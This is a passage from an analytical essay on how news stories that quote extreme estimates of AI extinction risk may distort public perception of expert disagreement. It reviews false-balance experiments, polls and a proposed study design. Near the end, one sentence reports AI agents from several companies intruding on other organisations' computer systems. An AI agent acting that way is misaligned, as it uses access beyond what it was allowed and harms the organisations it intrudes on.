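The largest single test available is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), which had 10,527 participants. Beforehand, they underestimated the 97 percent consensus by an average of 12 percentage points. Some then read a message stating it, with these effects compared with a control group:

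| Outcome | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| More accurate view of the consensus | 0.47 |
| Belief in climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

The message changed people's perception of what experts think five to nine times as much as it changed their own beliefs or worry. The study cites two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, that found a similar pattern. One found that messages about climate change, including consensus messages, had no effect on support for public action. The study's own participants were not representative of their countries, since 68 percent had a university degree and 82 percent lived in urban areas.

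*The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a critique of the gateway model, cites other null results. One is a partial replication by Dixon, Hmielowski and Ma, in which consensus messages did not change beliefs about climate change. Another is an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, which found no effect on support for climate policy and a "backfire" effect among politically sophisticated Republicans. But the paper is a reanalysis of one influential experiment, and it states that it does not try to weigh the evidence as a whole.

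PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes two experiments that also provide evidence for the model. Misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and people with lower estimates tended to worry less and to support action less. This correlation is weaker evidence than a direct effect on support would be, because people who doubt the scientists may differ from others in many ways.

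Koehler also asked participants in the economics experiment whether economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Those who had read opposing comments were less inclined to say they did, again mainly on the issues with strong agreement. But someone could think experts agree too little to guide policy and still support a particular law.

The evidence on trust is weaker. In the third film experiment, people who had read opposed excerpts felt slightly less certain than people who saw only the counts that they could judge a film from its reviews, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Confidence in film reviews is also different from trust in scientists.

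For AI, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Climate scientists agree that the danger is real, so a reader who believes they are divided has less reason to worry. A reader who sees one AI expert at 99 percent and another near zero might settle on 50 percent and become far more worried than most researchers. Another might decide that nobody knows anything and ignore the subject. A third might think that such ignorance about a possible extinction justifies strict regulation. An average across these readers could show no effect even if the story had misled all of them about the experts.

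### Telling audiences how many experts hold each view

The usual remedy for false balance is a weight-of-evidence statement. Imundo and Rapp (2022) tested such statements in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's argument made people think that experts agreed less, even when a scientist with the consensus view appeared alongside. The contrarian's expertise made no difference. But people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement did not come to think that experts agreed less, and some of their beliefs and perceptions became more accurate.

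In Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, Imundo and Rapp call such statements a promising way for journalists to include fringe voices without presenting a consensus as a controversy.

This seems to contradict Koehler, whose participants had an exact count and still gave too much weight to the opposed comments. But the studies may have used different comparisons. Suppose 97 percent of experts agree, and people who know nothing guess 80 percent. Two opposed quotations lower the guess to 70 percent, a statement alone raises it to 95, and the quotations and statement together produce a guess of 90. People who see both guess more accurately than people who see neither, as Imundo and Rapp found, but less accurately than people who see only the statement, as Koehler found. A reporter who wants to keep both guests can therefore expect a statement to reduce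 the distortion a good deal but not remove it.

The way a report presents expert disagreement probably affects how readers judge it. Koehler cites a 2015 study by Katherine Kortenkamp and Bianca Basten in which describing one expert in words as holding a minority view did not completely undo the effect of false balance. Dixon and colleagues found that a numerical statement did more to correct readers' beliefs about vaccines and autism when it appeared with a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority.

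In the 27-country study, some participants were also told that 88 percent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but this worked no better than the shorter message. Beforehand, their average guesses were about 85 percent for the consensus and 84 percent for the crisis. People may have had only a general sense that most scientists agree, rather than separate ideas about the two.

The short message worked best for people who had not heard it before and those who most underestimated the consensus. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because few people are likely to know the results of surveys of AI researchers.

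Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, describe two other options for organisers of debates. In "outnumbering", the organiser invites more people from the majority than from the minority. In "forewarning", the host explains the false-balance effect before the discussion begins. Outnumbering would be awkward in debates about AI risk because it needs a large panel. If ten guests' views matched the distribution of answers to ESPAI's first extinction question, at most one guest would give a near-certain figure. Forewarning takes only a sentence, in which the host could say that the programme chose these guests because they disagree.

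A reporter could also show the full range of expert opinion. In Koehler's film experiments, the people who saw only the count had something close to this, and they gave clearly different estimates for the praised films and the mixed ones. But Fisher and Keil's participants sorted data into two groups even when they saw it in a chart, so readers might still see two camps in a chart of researchers' estimates. A few clear categories with a count for each may work better than a detailed graph, though none of these studies compared the two for expert probabilities.

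### Applying the results to AI extinction risk

Most of these experiments had a clear standard of accuracy. Researchers knew how many climate scientists accepted the consensus, how many critics liked a film, and that vaccines do not cause autism. Experts have no consensus on AI extinction, and the answer is not known, so there is no agreed ratio of worried to unworried guests for a balanced story.

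Researchers' estimates don't divide neatly into two sides. A reporter who invites one AI researcher from the lower half of the estimates and one from the upper half has chosen proportionately. On ESPAI's first extinction question, the person in the middle of the lower half probably answered about 1 percent, and the person in the middle of the upper half about 20 percent. Yampolskiy and LeCun also come from different halves, but each is far from the middle of his half. The charge of false balance therefore applies much more to Yampolskiy's near-certainty than to worry about AI in general.

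Koehler's economics results offer some support for the coverage. On issues where economists really disagreed, opposed comments hardly changed how large people thought the disagreement was. AI researchers also really disagree about extinction, so by this reasoning two opposed guests would not mislead audiences much.

The film experiments suggest the opposite. The two excerpts moved estimates towards the middle of the scale. This had little effect on films with mixed reviews, which were already near the middle, but it lowered estimates for praised films, which scored near 90. The median p(doom) of 5 percent is even closer to the end of its scale, so the same shift would make typical researchers seem more worried than they are. The shift was only a few points in Koehler's experiments, but his participants saw a full count, which most news audiences do not.

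Researchers also agree more on some questions about AI than on others. Reporting that "researchers put the risk at 5 percent" would imply a consensus that doesn't exist. But a reporter can accurately say that near-certainty is rare in the field, because at least 91 percent of those who answered ESPAI's first extinction question gave a figure below 90 percent. That could sound too reassuring on its own, so the reporter should also mention how many researchers gave 10 percent or more.

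An experiment could test the claim about AI coverage directly by asking readers to sort 100 imaginary researchers by their estimates of extinction risk: below 1 percent, 1 to 10, 10 to 90, and 90 or above. The readers' answers would show whether a story had made them imagine two camps, and AI Impacts' public data would provide the correct numbers for comparison.

In the meantime, reporters can add a short paragraph about the survey to any story that quotes an extreme figure. It could go before or after the quotation, since the order of the count and the comments made no difference to perceived agreement in Koehler's economics experiment. To avoid Decrypt's mistake of confusing the size of the risk with the share of people who are worried, the version below uses percentages only for the risk and words for the number of researchers. No experiment has tested this paragraph, but it is accurate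 and has fewer than 80 words:

In 2023, about 1,300 AI researchers estimated the chance that advances in AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. About half said 5 percent or less, but nearly half said 10 percent or more. Fewer than one in ten said 90 percent or more. These are rough personal guesses, and researchers' views may have changed since.

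## Experiments and polls on public impressions of AI extinction risk

Several teams have tested how people respond to messages about AI extinction risk, varying the subject of headlines, the tone of articles or the arguments for worrying. None appears to have compared extreme figures with middle ones or measured how much people think experts disagree.

### Headlines about extinction and about present harms

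The largest of these studies tested a different complaint about the news, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance. Of the participants, 1,500 lived in Britain and the rest in the United States.

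Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed some of these ratings. The last column adjusts for the large number of hypotheses tested.

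| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
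| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made existential harm seem somewhat more plausible and did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the third experiment, participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm whichever headlines they had read. Reading five alarming headlines in a row, with no opposing view, raised perceived existential risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

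These experiments tested the effect of a headline's theme without testing the effect of different probabilities. Headlines about a 10 percent and a 99 percent chance of extinction would both belong in the existential group. No participant read a prediction of doom alongside a dismissal or had to say what experts think.

Alarm also seems a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

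### Tests of tone and argument

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk, one fearful, one hopeful and one a mixture of both. Participants then rated the existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

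The fearful article raised the ratings most. Its readers chose 1 a third as often as the control group did, and 9 percent of them chose 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. A single article can therefore move some people, but not most, to the top of the scale. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which offset part of its effect. The articles differed in content as well as tone, so fear may not explain the whole difference.

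In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, ran a smaller study using real news items. It asked 350 Americans to estimate the chance of human extinction before and after they read or watched one of seven items. Yudkowsky's TIME essay raised the average answer by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. Another TIME essay, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, raised it by about 4 points, one of the two smallest increases. Interviews with Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, who were arguing for a pause, raised it by about 9 points.

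An author's near-certainty did not reliably predict an item's effect. But with only 50 people per item, a few very high answers could explain differences of this size. The study also had no control group, and people who see the same question twice may guess what the researchers hope to find.

AI Impacts came closest to testing the researchers' median in an informal four-round survey of about 570 Americans, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants gave a p(doom), read one of eleven arguments, and gave a p(doom) again. In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it.

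One argument was based on expert opinion and gave 5 percent as an example of experts' estimates. It did worse at raising people's estimates than any other argument, including a sham one about AI and music. A reader of the post convincingly suggested that this was because the 5 percent figure gave many participants a reason to lower their estimates, which had started at a median of 11 percent and a mean of 24 percent. If that is right, telling Americans the survey median would reassure more of them than it would frighten.

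A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested a follow-up testing named experts with more extreme estimates, such as Hinton, Bengio and Musk, with LeCun for contrast. AI Impacts does not seem to have run it.

In the first round of the AI Impacts study, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose slightly overall. Forty people is too small a sample to be conclusive, but the results hint that a story quoting both a worried expert and a dismissive one might leave readers less worried than before.

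### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

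Both surveys used ESPAI's first extinction question, with the added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and the median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

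| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. Newcomers changed their minds most, which matters because most people who follow the news are new to the subject. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people.

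The average of 50 percent before the event does not show what Americans in general think, because the respondents had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. The instruction to assume unimpeded development probably raised their answers, and the choice of ranges may have too, since only one of the seven was below 5 percent. AI Impacts found that people gave much lower estimates when they could press a button for "less than 1 percent" or "1 to 5 percent" than when they typed a number or moved a slider.

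The change afterwards is also hard to interpret. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher figure after hearing the case for one, although the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group, and one of the two investigators was the speaker whose persuasiveness was being measured. It suggests that an hour with one very pessimistic guest and a well-prepared host can raise newcomers' estimates, at least for the evening. Kestin and Soares did not ask audience members whether they thought other experts agreed with Soares.

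### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown people the researcher median, a near-certain figure, a near-zero figure or a mixture, and then measured perceived expert disagreement. It would not be hard to run. Participants would read one of seven versions of the same short article:

| Version | Estimates in the article |
|---|---|
| No figures | None |
| Median | About half of surveyed researchers say 5% or less |
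| One near-certain expert | 99% |
| One near-zero expert | 0.01% |
| Two extremes | 99% and 0.01% |
| Two middle figures | 20% and 1% |
| Two extremes with context | 99% and 0.01%, plus the survey result |

The length, arguments and experts' job titles should stay the same, and the experts should be unnamed or invented so that fame does not affect the result. Participants would then do the sorting exercise described earlier, with 100 imaginary researchers, before giving their own p(doom).

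The most useful comparison is between the version with two extreme figures and the version with two middle figures. Both quote a worried expert and a relaxed one, so any difference in the sorting would come from how extreme the figures are, not from the disagreement itself. The version with context would show how much of the distortion a weight-of-evidence statement removes.

The version without figures is just as necessary, because readers may already think there are two camps from films, politics or earlier news. If researchers compared the two-extremes group only with ESPAI's results, they would attribute that belief to the article even when readers already held it.

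The number of participants depends on the size of effect the researchers want to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) would require about 392 people per group, or about 2,750 across seven groups. Each of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had at least 3,000. A follow-up a week later would show whether the impression lasts, but it could not reproduce the effect of seeing the same two experts for years.

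The claim would gain support if people who read the two extreme figures placed more researchers at both ends than the other groups did, and more than ESPAI found there. If all seven groups sorted the researchers similarly, the choice of figures would matter less than critics suppose.

### Whether the public gathers at the ends or in the middle

The best polling evidence on the public's p(doom) is a June 2023 survey of 2,407 Americans by the think tank Rethink Priorities. Respondents gave the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports an estimated median of 15 percent and mean of 26 percent, after adjusting the results to match the US population. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and 13 percent of people said there was no chance.

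The public's answers had the same general shape as the researchers', with a peak near zero and a long tail of higher estimates, but the public's median was three times as high. The public does not seem to be split between people who answer near zero and people who answer near 100 percent.

Most other polls offer words instead of percentages. These are the full answers where pollsters have published them, apart from people who gave no opinion:

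| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| YouGov | Concern that a technology will end the human race | Very 14%, somewhat 26%, not very 26%, not at all 19% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, October 2025 | AI's risk to society, from lowest to highest | 2.9%, 11.5%, 37.0%, 28.7%, 19.9% |
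| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | What US AI companies should do | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep the current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | The pace of AI development | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |

None of these distributions has a peak at each end. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) describes the Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults, in which the middle of the five options was the most popular. Scored from 1 to 5, the answers have a standard deviation of about 1.03, well below the 1.41 that an even spread across the options would give. Nearly equal shares of Democrats (49 percent), Republicans (47 percent) and independents (50 percent) chose one of the two highest levels of risk.

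Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the most alarm. Even there, the share of respondents giving each answer falls steadily from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all", so opinion leans toward concern rather than splitting between the extremes. The YouGov question covers any technology, not just AI, and most answers fall in the two middle categories.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Yet only 12 percent wanted companies to stop development, according to figures collected in Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026). When Quinnipiac offered a halt "until their safety can be evaluated", 30 percent chose it. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC result about the speed of development,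 not extinction.

Being concerned also doesn't imply having a high p(doom). A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably be very concerned, so Quinnipiac's 73 percent could include many people whose estimates match the typical researcher's.

### How much the wording matters

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults that October, and 53 percent called it likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. The headline of Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) changed "likely" to "will". In the same poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. These shares add up to 114 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 14 percent called both outcomes likely. Both could be true, because an AI less intelligent than humans could still help start a nuclear war. But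 some respondents probably took "likely" to mean "possible".

Seven months later, the Economist/YouGov poll included a claim much closer to a near-certain figure. The pollsters asked 1,604 adult citizens about several statements without naming who had made them (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). One was Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. Twenty-two percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed.

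YouGov's (2026) poll shows that a minority of Americans are nearly certain AI will kill everyone, though this view is apparently more common among the public than among AI researchers. The poll doesn't support YouGov's conclusion that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat, because someone who puts the risk at 20 percent should also disagree with a flat statement that everyone will die.

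Rethink Priorities' surveys differed just as much. In April 2023, an estimated 66 percent of Americans chose "not at all likely" when asked about extinction from AI. In June, when respondents had to give a percentage instead, half the public put the risk at about 15 percent or higher. Daily worry about AI had hardly risen between the two surveys, so most of the difference must have come from how the question was asked. A newspaper could have cited the first result to report that Americans dismiss the risk, or the second to report that they fear it.

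### What the public thinks experts believe

The claim about news coverage concerns what people think experts believe about AI extinction risk. None of these polls included a question about that, and no other published poll seems to have included one. The 27-country climate study shows that such a question is easy to ask.

For its 2025 comparison of the public with AI experts, the Pew Research Center asked both groups for their own views. It found that 56 percent of the experts and 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The comparison does not show whether the public knows about this gap.

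People's own estimates of the risk cannot replace the missing question about what they think researchers believe. Suppose two people both put the risk at 15 percent. One thinks most researchers would give a similar figure. The other thinks researchers are split between 0 and 99 percent and has chosen a low compromise. Every existing poll would record the same answer from both, although only the second has a false impression of researchers' views.

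People also don't necessarily adopt the estimates they hear. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who supply many of the figures in the news. A reader might remember an executive's estimate of 25 percent but dismiss it as marketing.

### Why changes in concern cannot be traced to extreme figures

Concern about AI has risen and fallen since p(doom) entered the news. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In late 2024 the share was 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, and YouGov (2025) reported that concern rose again after March 2025.

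Concern fell between the two polls, a period that included the months in 2024 when Yampolskiy's near-certain figures spread from one outlet to another. This does not mean his figures reassured people, because the change reflects the combined effect of everything that happened between the polls. For example, many Americans also started using chatbots in that period, and familiarity may have calmed some of them.

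The effects of events in 2026 are even harder to separate. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported on 22 September that 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent a month earlier. Coxon resigned from Anthropic between the two polls. But over the preceding months, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other organisations' computer systems, Amodei had called for slower development, and Democrats had made AI an issue in the midterm elections. The three-point rise could also be chance. If each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points (3 × √2).

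Quinnipiac's polls suggest that the larger change came earlier. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. It was 53 percent in late September, after the most heavily publicised warning about extinction so far. The warning had no visible effect on answers to this question, though it may have changed how people think about extinction.

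Even a clear jump in September would be weak evidence about the effect of extreme figures, because the number in the news that month was Hubinger's "more than 10 percent". To isolate the effect of near-certain and near-zero figures, researchers would need to know who had seen them. They could survey the same people repeatedly and record which stories each had read, but people who choose a two-hour podcast with Yampolskiy probably already differ from everyone else, and only random assignment deals with that problem.
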